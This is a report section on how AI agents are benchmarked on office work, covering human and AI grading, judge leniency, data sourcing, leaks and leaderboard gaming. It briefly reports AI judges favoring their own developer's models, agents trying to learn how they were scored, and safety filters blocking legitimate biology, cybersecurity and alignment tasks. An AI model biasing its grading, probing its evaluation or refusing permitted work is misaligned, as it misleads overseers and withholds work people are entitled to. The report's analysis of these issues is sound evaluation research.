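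Double grading with discussion can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. Suppose again that each grader has a 30 percent chance of finding the rent email. A majority of three graders would find it 22 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the three finds it is 66 percent, and in a discussion that person can show it to the others. With two graders, the chance that at least one finds it is 51 percent.

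Adding a second grader takes much more time than discussing disagreements. At 109 minutes per deliverable, two graders need about 363 hours to grade 100 deliverables each. If they disagree on 29 and discuss each for half an hour, that adds only 29 hours of their combined time. They should record their verdicts before they talk, so that their agreement rate can still be measured and the more senior grader doesn't decide everything. Ma and colleagues did this when two of them classified how participants had used the agent. The two coded all the sessions separately, with a kappa of 0.84 for the participants' strategies and a weighted kappa of 0.65 for how much they delegated, and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

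Evaluators can also ask graders for evidence. A form might require them to list the files they opened, which would show whether they skipped the emails, and to say where they confirmed the October total. This takes longer, and the questions need careful wording. "Which invoice belongs to November?" gives the answer away. "Does the total match the ledger?" would lead graders to pass the memo that missed the email, because the ledger total is the wrong one to use.

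Bodhwani and colleagues offer some support for giving graders more evidence, although their graders were AI judges rather than people. Agents failed in 40.2 percent of a larger set of conversations. They failed in 32.7 percent of those accepted by a judge that saw only the conversation, and in 20.0 percent of those accepted by a judge that also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. The second judge was also instructed to consider whether the agent had solved the problem, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole difference.

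Graders probably need to specialize in the professional work they judge, but specialists can still miss errors. In Ma and colleagues' study, four of the six experienced participants who built a model had the hidden flaw in their notebooks, compared with seven of the nine less experienced ones. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided it were data scientists.

GDPval matches graders by occupation, which may still be too broad. A financial analyst who values companies might not think to check whether an invoice from the last day of October is really for November, which might be the first thing an analyst who prepares monthly budgets checks. But narrower matching leaves fewer qualified graders, and they are likely to charge more. Each also has to grade more of the memos, so one person's habits affect the score more.

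## AI judges checked against professionals

Few benchmark makers can afford to have professionals grade every new model, so most use AI judges. Grading often takes many verdicts, even when each one is simple. In GDP.pdf, for example, models answer questions about long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis runs every task five times, so scoring one model takes 6,375 verdicts. At a minute each, a person would need more than two and a half working weeks.

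AI judges receive different material in different benchmarks. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval gets the request, the reference files and two deliverables, much like a human grader. CoworkerBench's judge gets the messages and files as they stood at the end of the simulated workday. For each check, it also gets a one-sentence requirement, the relevant facts, and examples of what to accept and reject. It answers pass, fail or undecidable and quotes its evidence. A program looks up every quote. A quote that doesn't exist counts as the judge's error but doesn't change the verdict. A run with an undecidable check gets no score.

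### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues built their grader on GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with professionals' verdicts on the same deliverables. The grader agreed with a professional 65.7 percent of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time by the same measure.

The five-point gap in agreement understates the difference between the automated grader and a professional, because much of the agreement is chance. If each side wins half the comparisons and there are no ties, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.31 between the grader and a professional and 0.42 between two professionals. If graders make mistakes independently, the automated grader is right about 74 percent of the time and a professional about 82 percent.

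An AI judge's mistakes can also do more damage than a professional's, because one model grades every task. A professional who dislikes dense tables affects only the memos she grades, and a colleague with the opposite taste may offset her bias. If the model marks down dense tables, running it again won't correct the scores.

Agreement was lower on the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favor their own responses. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 published tasks because the grader can't handle them, including three that require programming languages other than Python. The grader has no internet access and processes sounds other than speech poorly. It also lacks some fonts, so a professional's document may display differently for grading than it did on her computer. A newer model might grade better than GPT-5, but today's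 agents also produce work that is harder to tell from a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### A judge that knows what to look for

Barres and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as CoworkerBench's judge and had people review its verdicts on 953 checks. Reviewers made their own decision on each check before seeing the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge 93.1 percent of the time and with a second reviewer 90.4 percent of the time. Agreement with the judge was still higher after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.61 between reviewers.

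But overall agreement is a poor measure of how many failures the judge misses, because most checks pass. Reviewers gave 1,622 answers about DeepSeek's verdicts, not counting runs that a different model judged. They failed the check in 234 of those answers, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 86 percent of the time. DeepSeek passed 29.5 percent of the checks that a reviewer failed. Some of those failures may be reviewers' mistakes, since two reviewers disagreed on about one check in ten.

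The judge and reviewers agreed least on whether an agent had kept information confidential, giving the same answer 81.7 percent of the time. Two reviewers agreed with each other on only 78.8 percent of those answers, so people find these cases hard too.

A run has to pass every check, so a disagreement on a single check can change the verdict on the whole run. A reviewer and the judge gave the same verdict on 82.0 percent of runs, and two reviewers did so on 73.9 percent. When the judge graded 1,057 runs three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times on 98.1 percent of them. This suggests that the judge makes few random errors, but it could still repeat the same mistake each time it grades a run.

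### The same work without the checks

To find out how much the checks matter, Barres and colleagues had five models evaluate 446 runs without the checks. The models received what the agent could see at the start of the day, followed by a transcript of what it did. They read each run three times and judged whether the agent had handled the workday well.

| Judge without the checks | Approved runs that had passed | Rejected runs that had failed | Difference in rejections for its own model's failed runs |
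|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 69% | −33 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 38% | −4 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95% | 30% | −25 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 30% | −24 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 22% | +7 points |

Four of the five judges missed more than half of the failed runs. Astra caught more, but it also rejected 30 percent of the runs that had passed.

Barres and colleagues then looked at the failed checks in runs that a judge had approved, counting only checks that every quality reviewer had rated fair. In 47 percent of cases, the judge's explanation never mentioned the failure. In 39 percent, it described what the agent did and called it correct. In the remaining 14 percent, the explanation named the problem, but the judge approved the run anyway.

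In two TV station runs, for example, the agent offered an advertiser a slot without the sales manager's approval. The five judges read these runs 30 times in total and approved them every time. In 19 of their explanations, they described the offer and approved of it. Fable 5.2 wrote that the agent had the authority to schedule the slot.

The judges could see the rule in the advertiser's contract but, like the agent, failed to apply it. With the checks, a judge only has to find out whether the offer went out before the sales manager's written approval, because people have already decided that this matters. Similarly, a judge with a rubric can check whether the budget memo reports $18,000 under budget, without having to discover the email about the rent and work out what it means.

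Astra's results support this explanation. When given the checks, it agreed with DeepSeek on 178 of 180 verdicts on whole runs, so it could grade these tasks. But the two tests used different runs, and judges given the checks read the final messages and files instead of a transcript. "Handled well" is a looser standard than passing every check. The failure verdicts also came from DeepSeek rather than from people.

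### How leniency raises scores

CoworkerBench's reviewers gave their own verdicts, then saw the judge's and discussed their disagreements. They ended up agreeing with one another on every check in 150 runs. The judge had passed 73 of these runs and the reviewers passed 65. All eight differences were runs that the judge passed and the reviewers failed, so 11 percent of the judge's passes were wrong by the reviewers' standard. With so few runs, the true share could be from 4 to 19 percent. It may also be higher than the reviewers' verdicts suggest, because seeing the judge's verdicts could have swayed them to agree with it.

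Let *p* be an agent's true pass rate, *f* the share of bad runs that the judge passes and *m* the share of good runs that it fails. Then

measured pass rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f.

The judge passed 8 of the 85 runs that the reviewers failed, so *f* is 9.4 percent, and *m* is zero. An agent with a true pass rate of 20 percent would score 27.5 percent, and one with a true rate of 70 percent would score 72.8 percent. The weaker agent gains more because it has more bad runs for the judge to pass. Leniency raises both scores and narrows the measured gap between the agents from 50 points to 45.

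It also makes agents look more reliable. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 12.5 percent chance of succeeding in all of three independent runs. With this judge, its measured success rate is 54.7 percent for one run and, if the judge's errors are also independent, 16.4 percent for all three.

Barres and colleagues warn that their scores may be too high but don't correct them. The reviewed runs came from only two models and were mostly on earlier versions of the tasks, and the judge may repeat an error across an agent's three runs. If 11 percent of Astra's passes were also wrong, its single-run score would fall from 68.2 to about 61 percent.

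Comparison with a second judge gave more evidence that DeepSeek is lenient. DeepSeek and Astra graded the same 60 runs three times and disagreed on 36 verdicts on individual checks. In 35 of these, Astra failed the check and DeepSeek passed it. But those runs had also failed another check, so the two judges' majority verdicts matched on all 60 runs. All-or-nothing scoring kept the leniency from changing the verdicts here, because a bad run passes only if the judge misses everything wrong with it.

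### Leaderboards without professional graders

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but replaces the professional graders with AI judges. Artificial Analysis runs the agents in its own harness, which gives them a command line and web access. The judges then compare two agents' deliverables blind, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a rotating panel of leading models as judges and set the human deliverables at 1000 points. Using several models reduces the effect of any one model's biases, but not of biases they all share, such as a preference for clean charts.

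OpenAI's results offer a rough check on the AI panel. GPT-5.5 had 1531 points when the panel was introduced, according to the wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru. Its lead of 531 points over the human deliverables implies a score of about 95.5 percent against them, with a tie counting as half a win. OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 on GDPval, even though it counted ties as full wins. The panel seems to rate the model's work more highly, compared with people's, than OpenAI's graders did. But the harnesses differed, and the Elo figure is a prediction from all of a model's comparisons rather than a count of its wins over people. The gap is a reason to test the panel against professionals, but it doesn't prove that the panel is biased.

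Readers of the current leaderboard can't make even this rough comparison from the rating alone. Artificial Analysis changed the scale in September to keep ratings more stable as new models join, and version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points instead of fixing people at 1000. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Their margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the three could be due to chance. More comparisons by the same judges would shrink those margins but wouldn't show whether professionals agree with the order.

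Arena's AutoEval, launched in July, is designed to predict human votes. Arena trained a model on millions of votes to give any reply to a prompt a single score. To rate a newly released model, AutoEval works in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from the site, each with a reply from another model.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. AutoEval scores both replies and turns the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new one.
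4. Arena combines these predicted votes with people's votes on other models to calculate a rating.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the replies' scores in place of the agents' strengths. For instance, if the new model's reply scores 1.2 and the other reply scores 0.8, the new model gets 60 percent of a vote. This keeps some of the uncertainty that a simple win or loss would hide.

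Arena trained a version of AutoEval on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings from real votes. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-rated one over 90 percent of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. It also predicted votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. Arena publishes an AutoEval rating within an hour, labels it as such and updates it once enough people have voted.

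AutoEval covers chat, images and coding, but not the long office tasks in Agent Mode. If Arena extended it to those tasks, it would still learn what voters prefer, including any preference for a memo that looks good but has the wrong total. Arena also has to keep retraining AutoEval because people's expectations change.

A judge whose rankings correlate well with actual success across many models can also misrank models that perform similarly, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. In Bodhwani and colleagues' customer service tests, the judge's ranking of 25 agent setups correlated at 0.94 with their actual success. But when two setups' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for pairs that were far apart. Among the better half of the setups, more than half of the pairs were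 this close.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than people prefer them. This increase is relative, so if people preferred a model's answer in 40 percent of contests, the model would prefer it in 68 percent.

Comparing AI judges with people matters because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of this preference reflects better work, but that it does harm where the judge itself makes mistakes. A model that would overlook the rent email when writing the budget memo may also overlook it when grading one.

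Bodhwani and colleagues found that judges rated agents built on models from their own developer 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. CoworkerBench's judges also showed a bias when they worked without the checks. The last column of the table above compares each judge's rejections with the other judges' on the same failed runs, adjusted for each judge's overall strictness. Astra, Gemini and Grok caught far fewer failures when their own model had done the work. The figures for Opus and Fable could be due to chance.

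Barres and colleagues hadn't told the judges which model they were grading, so hiding names wasn't enough. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to disguise the writing itself. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the differences in style. They suggest that models can recognize their own work by its meaning as well as its wording.

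Testers can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by using a judge from a different developer, though that is hard on a leaderboard that includes every major developer. Giving the judge specific checks to grade with may help more. When DeepSeek and Astra graded with the checks, DeepSeek's extra leniency toward its own model was only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. That test covered just two agents on 30 tasks, so a larger bias could appear with other models.

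### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Testers can let a judge grade every run, have professionals regrade a random sample, and use the difference to correct the judge's average. Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describe how to combine many AI labels with a few human ones in this way. The statistics are the same as for filling in missing user ratings, but here the testers choose which runs people grade, so they can make the sample random. The formula is

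estimate = judge's average (all runs) + average of (professional's verdict − judge's verdict) (regraded runs),

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

Suppose the judge passes 70 percent of 1,000 runs. Professionals regrade 100 of them, chosen at random, and pass 60. The judge had passed 72 of the same 100. The average gap is 60 − 72, or −12 points, so the estimated pass rate is 70 − 12, or 58 percent.

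The professionals passed 60 percent of the runs in the sample, but the judge passed a slightly higher share of runs there than overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The correction adjusts for this and, if the judge is good, also makes the estimate more precise. If all the disagreements are runs that the judge passed and the professionals failed, the margin of error is about 7 points. With the 100 human verdicts alone, it would be nearly 10 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 200 human verdicts.

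A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose that the judge wrongly passes 22 of the 100 runs and wrongly fails 10. The average gap is still −12 points and the estimate is still 58 percent, but the margin of error is now about 11 points. The testers would have done better to ignore the judge. They can also give its verdicts less weight by multiplying both of its averages by a number λ between 0 and 1:

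estimate = professionals' average + λ × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on the sample).

This gives 58 percent when λ is 1 and the professionals' 60 percent when λ is 0. The less closely the judge's verdicts track the professionals', the lower λ should be.

The correction fails if the sample isn't random. For example, if professionals recheck only the runs that the judge failed, they can find good work that it rejected but not bad work that it passed. The correction could then only raise the score, even if the judge is too lenient. Testers can regrade more of some kinds of runs, but they have to weight the results to compensate.

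The gap between a judge's pass rate and professionals' may also differ from one agent to another. Suppose that a judge passes 70 percent of two agents' runs, and professionals would pass 58 percent of the first agent's and 68 percent of the second's. Correcting both by the average gap of −7 points gives each of them 63 percent and hides a ten-point difference. This is a particular danger if the judge favors one agent. Bodhwani and colleagues found that adjusting their judges' scores using some agents and types of customers didn't carry over to others. Testers therefore need a new sample when they change the agent, the tasks or the judge.

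Ranking agents with similar scores takes a lot of regrading. In the example with the good judge, measuring the gap to within 2 points would take about 1,000 human verdicts per agent, or about 1,800 hours at GDPval's average of 109 minutes per verdict. A sample of 100 runs is enough to show that a judge is much too lenient, but a dangerous error that occurs in 1 percent of runs would appear in it only about once.

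The estimate also can't be more accurate than the professionals' verdicts. If the analysts who regrade the October memos never open the emails, they will pass memos that a judge with a good rubric correctly failed. The correction would then make the agent's score higher and less accurate.

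## Confidential material, leaked tasks and gaming

The October budget memo makes a good test partly because everything in the folder comes from a real office. But the ledger shows what each supplier charges, the emails include the names of the analyst's colleagues, and the files belong to her employer. She can sell a benchmark maker her own time and judgment, but she usually can't give permission on behalf of her employer or the facilities manager.

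### Files from past jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data firm, were asking contractors for documents, spreadsheets and code produced in past or current jobs, along with the requests that had prompted them (summarized in Abdullahi, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*). OpenAI planned to compare its models' work with these files. It also accepted invented examples if they were realistic.

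OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information first and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for doing so, but each contractor had to decide what was confidential. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was putting itself at great risk by trusting them with this. The contractors take a risk too, because sharing even a cleaned file can violate a nondisclosure agreement with a former employer. If the analyst's agreement covers spending figures, sharing them would violate it even if she deleted the suppliers' names.

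Patwardhan and colleagues removed information that could identify the professionals who wrote GDPval's public tasks, but an employer might still recognize its own project in a task.

### Buying a company's archive

AI companies can also buy work records in bulk without asking the people who wrote them. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for records of the defunct Spirit Airlines with a $10 million bid, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘Adding insult to injury’*. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents and CoworkerBench, had bid $7.5 million. The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, so Google's bid came to less than two cents per message.

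The flight attendants' union objected that the sale terms protected customers better than employees. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) make the same criticism in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. They are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief supporting the union. Google said it would receive no personal information, because a third party would remove it first. The union didn't try to stop the sale, and it withdrew its objection in November after winning new limits on the data and safeguards for removing identities, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*.

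Google wanted the archive to improve its products and models, and hasn't announced a benchmark based on it. But the same records could supply realistic folders for tests, and many smaller archives are for sale. TechSpot reports that SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. OpenAI considered buying records from closed businesses but decided against it, partly because it doubted that anyone could remove all the personal information.

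### What realism each safeguard costs

Removing names from work files may not hide who people are. Suppose every email calls the facilities manager "Person 14". The agent can still tell that the person who manages the lease also wrote about the rent. But anyone else with the files can connect the messages too, and a few emails about leases and broken elevators might be enough for a former colleague to recognize her. This was one of the union's concerns about the Spirit data. Giving her a new label in each email would make her harder to trace, but the agent would lose a clue that the analyst had. Removing dates and amounts as well could make the task impossible, because the agent couldn't match the email to the invoice. In EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, Tobin-Miyaji says it isn't clear that anonymizing can fully solve the privacy problem.

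The analyst could instead keep the late rent invoice and invent everything else, including the company, the suppliers and the 3,000 ledger lines. APEX-Agents' experts similarly simulated whole projects. This protects real people if the invented company doesn't resemble hers too closely. But invented files tend to contain only the problems their authors thought of. A real ledger might also have a supplier entered under two names and a small credit that nobody can explain. An agent has to work out whether these matter.

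Testing inside the company preserves all of this, along with the company's own software and habits. The files may still go to the agent's developer, unless the company runs the model itself. Lu and colleagues designed AlphaEval's process so that any organization could use it to build its own tests.

Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 17 had little confidence that a model update had improved their product. Seven had no explicit criteria for good work, and 19 relied on developers to do the testing as a side task. Outsiders also learn little from a company's internal tests, because they can't inspect the files or run their own agents on the same work.

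### A break-in at a data supplier

Firms that recruit professionals for AI developers hold personal information about thousands of people, and sometimes their clients' secrets as well. In March 2026, hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool that many companies use to connect software to AI models. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder used the code to get into Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded experts' personal information. Mercor told its experts in early April that it was investigating, and in late June it told those affected what the intruder had taken and offered them two years of credit monitoring.

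Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed datasets used by Mercor's customers. If the stolen data included a private benchmark's tasks and answers, people could keep using the benchmark without knowing that it had leaked.

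Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. The lawsuits allege, among other things, that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

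### Pay, consent and replacement

Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) says that firms such as Mercor and Surge AI pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour, but few people can count on that every day. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Mercor has tens of thousands of experts and pays its contractors more than $2 million a day in total. If it had 20,000 experts, that would average about $100 per person per day, though many of them probably don't work every day. Some contractors also complained of intrusive surveillance.

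Many professionals worry that they are training their own replacements. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's business as speeding up the replacement of people with AI. Some who worry about this can't afford to turn the work down. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India, says she applied for an AI training job because her reporting didn't cover her bills.

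A promise to use professionals' feedback only for testing wouldn't fully answer this concern. GDPval's graders criticized GPT-5's formatting, for example, and OpenAI reduced such errors by changing the model's instructions, without further training.

Professionals should know what they are agreeing to. A consent form could say whether a developer may train on their work, which companies will receive it, and what happens if they change their minds. If they do, a benchmark maker can delete their task from the next version of the test, but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it.

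### When tasks leak

Once a benchmark maker publishes the budget task, copies of it can end up in the text that developers collect for training. An agent may then have seen the answer before the test. If a share *c* of the tasks has leaked, and the agent succeeds at a rate *q* on those and *p* on the rest, then

measured success rate = (1 − c) × p + c × q.

Suppose an agent would solve 50 percent of the tasks without having seen any of them. If a fifth of the tasks have leaked and it solves 95 percent of those, its score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95, or 59 percent. It would rank above a better agent that has seen none of the tasks and scores 55 percent.

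Testers can check for memorized answers by changing the facts in a task. If they lower the October budget from $600,000 to $590,000, the correct answer changes from $18,000 under budget to $8,000 under budget. An agent that still reports $18,000 may be repeating an answer it has seen.

This check doesn't catch training on close copies. A developer could pay professionals for hundreds of budget memos in which a late October invoice belongs to November. The trained agent would pass the changed task because it has learned to look for such invoices. That skill is useful, but the agent's score would exaggerate how well it handles other problems, such as a supplier who billed twice. Testers need tasks from people who haven't seen the originals to measure how well it handles those.

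### Public, private and new tasks

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark for mistakes. Hua and colleagues, for example, found the gaps in APEX-SWE's tests only because they could read the test code. If the tasks had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust the scores, and they couldn't have checked whether the instructions were fair or the tasks resembled the work they were supposed to represent.

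GDPval combines the two approaches, since OpenAI has published only a sixth of the tasks. Comparing an agent's scores on the published and unpublished tasks can help detect leaks if the two groups are otherwise about equally hard. But OpenAI also develops models, so its unpublished tasks aren't secret from every developer. Even an independent tester usually has to send a private task to the developer's servers to run the agent. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the task or training on it, but outsiders can't easily verify that the developer complies.

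Secrecy also has to hold during the test, because investigators found in 2026 that agents had tried to learn how they were being scored.

The third option is to keep replacing the tasks. In CoArena, the design for comparing agents on users' own requests, Kovuru and Jannu count a task as contaminated if it existed before the later of the two agents' training cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends). A memo task written in November is safe for agents with cutoffs in June and August, but not for a model whose training data runs through December.

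This reasoning depends on the task being new. CoArena checks submitted tasks for near-duplicates, but the paper describes comparing them only with the same user's recent tasks, so the check might miss a task pasted in from an old public benchmark. Kovuru and Jannu also haven't measured how much leakage their design prevents.

New tasks make it harder to compare scores over time, because a later set may be easier than an earlier one. They are also expensive when professionals write them. At GDPval's average of 404 minutes per task, replacing the human deliverables for 220 tasks would take about 1,500 hours, not including review or grading.

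CoArena can also turn an agent's failed run into a training exercise with the same starting files and instruction, plus an automatic grader. Developers could use these exercises to fix weaknesses quickly, but they would also be training their agents on the kinds of requests that CoArena's users tend to make. Higher ratings might therefore be a less reliable guide to how the agents perform elsewhere.

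### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also raise their scores without seeing any tasks in advance, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers do this. The study covered about two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena didn't require developers to publish all their results, and Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

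A developer who tests several versions and picks the highest-rated one can benefit from luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a margin of error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. With three versions, it would be about 4 points too high. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove this advantage, but the developer would still have learned which style of answer voters like.

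Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7 percent between them. They then trained models on different amounts of this data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The experiment shows that a developer can do much better on Arena-style questions by training on them, but not how much any company had gained this way.

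Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as removed. Singh and colleagues argue that such removals make ratings less reliable. For example, a removed model keeps a rating based on older questions and opponents, while newer models face different ones.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena and suspected that the site was showing one of them too rarely. They disclosed this conflict of interest. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score, limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, and apply the same rules to all developers when choosing which models to show or remove.

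Arena disputed the paper's findings in 2025. It said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to test more wasn't unfair to the others. This answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about publishing only the best result. If every developer could test 27 versions and publish the best, all their scores could be too high, and the developers that could afford to test the most versions would still gain the most.

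Arena now explains more of what it does. In its public log, it dates and describes changes to the scoring and directs readers to GitHub for a record of removed models. In May 2026, it reported that when it turned an ordinary chat into a contest, models from the same developer as the earlier replies had an advantage, and it began correcting for this. But in the log's entries from May through October, Arena announced neither a limit on private versions nor a requirement to publish every score. The weights in its agent scores also don't even out the amount of data each developer gets.

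### Selling the training and the test

Mercor and Surge AI sell training data to AI developers and also publish benchmarks, including CoworkerBench and DAYJOB. They are well placed to do so because they already know thousands of professionals who can write and check realistic tasks. But a benchmark that current models fail gives developers a reason to buy training data. If a developer then buys data that resembles the test, its next model may score higher, which makes the data look effective.

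Readers can't judge how serious this conflict is unless each company discloses which of the developers it ranks are customers and whether they bought data for similar tasks. The conflict doesn't mean that either company has rigged a benchmark. Arena has a related conflict, since it both sells evaluations and publishes rankings.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors sometimes write scoring guides that developers use both to train models and to evaluate them. An agent that gets points during training for saying which budget it used will learn to say so. If the test uses the same criterion, the agent's score will rise even if it has become no better at finding the right budget.

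Using different tasks for training and testing helps, but splitting them at random isn't enough. An analyst who writes ten budget tasks may put a late invoice in several of them. If some of those go into training and others into the test, the agent will have practiced handling late invoices before being tested on them. A company that sells both training and test tasks should therefore keep all of one professional's tasks in the same set.

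## What benchmark scores say about real workplaces

Even if nobody has leaked or gamed a benchmark's tasks, a finance director still has to work out what the score means for her department. The best agents' recent scores on professional work range from 3 to 85 percent:

| Benchmark | Date | Best score | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | April 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | At least as good as a professional's deliverable |
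| APEX-Agents | Late November 2026 | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Meets every criterion in a short rubric |
| CoworkerBench | November 2026 | 68.2% on a single run, 50.0% in all three runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Passes every check on a simulated workday |
| Agents' Last Exam | Late 2026 | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Completes the whole task, usually as checked by a program |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
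| GDPx | Late November 2026 | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Earns credit on very hard tasks, all or nothing in finance and law |
| AA-Briefcase | June 2026 | 3% (Claude Fable 5) | Meets every criterion on tasks from projects that last weeks |

The AA-Briefcase figure is from the benchmark's launch and is probably out of date, but the newer headline results are Elo ratings rather than pass rates. The GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores come from the companies that made the top-scoring models.

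### How 85 percent and 12 percent can both be true

The best score on GDPx was 12 percent when it launched in early November, while OpenAI had listed a score of 84.9 percent on GDPval half a year earlier. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a company has 80 routine tasks and 20 very hard ones, and an agent succeeds at 95 percent of the routine tasks and 12 percent of the hard ones. The agent would score 78 percent on a benchmark that samples all the work, but 12 percent on one that uses only the hard tasks.

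The two benchmarks also compare agents with different things. GDPval compares an agent's work with a human's, so an agent's budget memo that misses the rent invoice can still tie if the human's memo misses it too. Both memos would fail if they were graded against the correct answer. GDPx's launch leaderboard, by Kan and colleagues, lists 20 models but no people, so a reader can't tell whether 12 percent is far below a specialist's score or close to it.

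Kan and colleagues say that safety filters lowered the overall GDPx scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by blocking some requests, so some of the lost points don't reflect ability. The filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A biology company should count a blocked request as a failure, because it gets no work out of the model. For a finance department, blocked tasks in those three fields only make the overall score harder to interpret.

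A new model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 Elo points over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase but lost about 45 on GDPval-AA v2, its own version of GDPval. Astra should therefore win about 63 percent of comparisons with Sol on the first benchmark and 44 percent on the second. On GDPval-AA v2, Astra took only 24 turns per task to Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. On AA-Briefcase, its analysis improved but its presentation got worse. Whether Astra is an upgrade for an office depends on whether the office needs better analysis or better presentation.

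### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on all three improve. But they argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that agents can do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

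In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in its files. Nobody changes the goal halfway through or sends back a draft with comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files the agent needs. Brand and Burnham consider this more realistic for freelance projects, which come with less background, than for office work. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unrelated half-finished projects, but its tasks are still isolated from the company's wider policies and strategy. Removing confidential details may also simplify the data.

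Scores have risen a lot since the review, when the best results were 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index and 30 percent on APEX-Agents, though Mercor has since revised the APEX-Agents tasks. These changes don't weaken Brand and Burnham's argument, which is about what the tasks leave out. For example, an agent could score 100 percent on GDPval without having to ask the facilities manager a question.

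They also found that GDPval scores can rise without agents doing better work. About 5 percent of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as one that asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent with web access can now look up what happened. That could add at most about five points to a score, which is too little to explain the rise since 2025.

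Brand and Burnham compare these benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in existing software, only a small part of a programmer's job. They expect agents that master the three benchmarks to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

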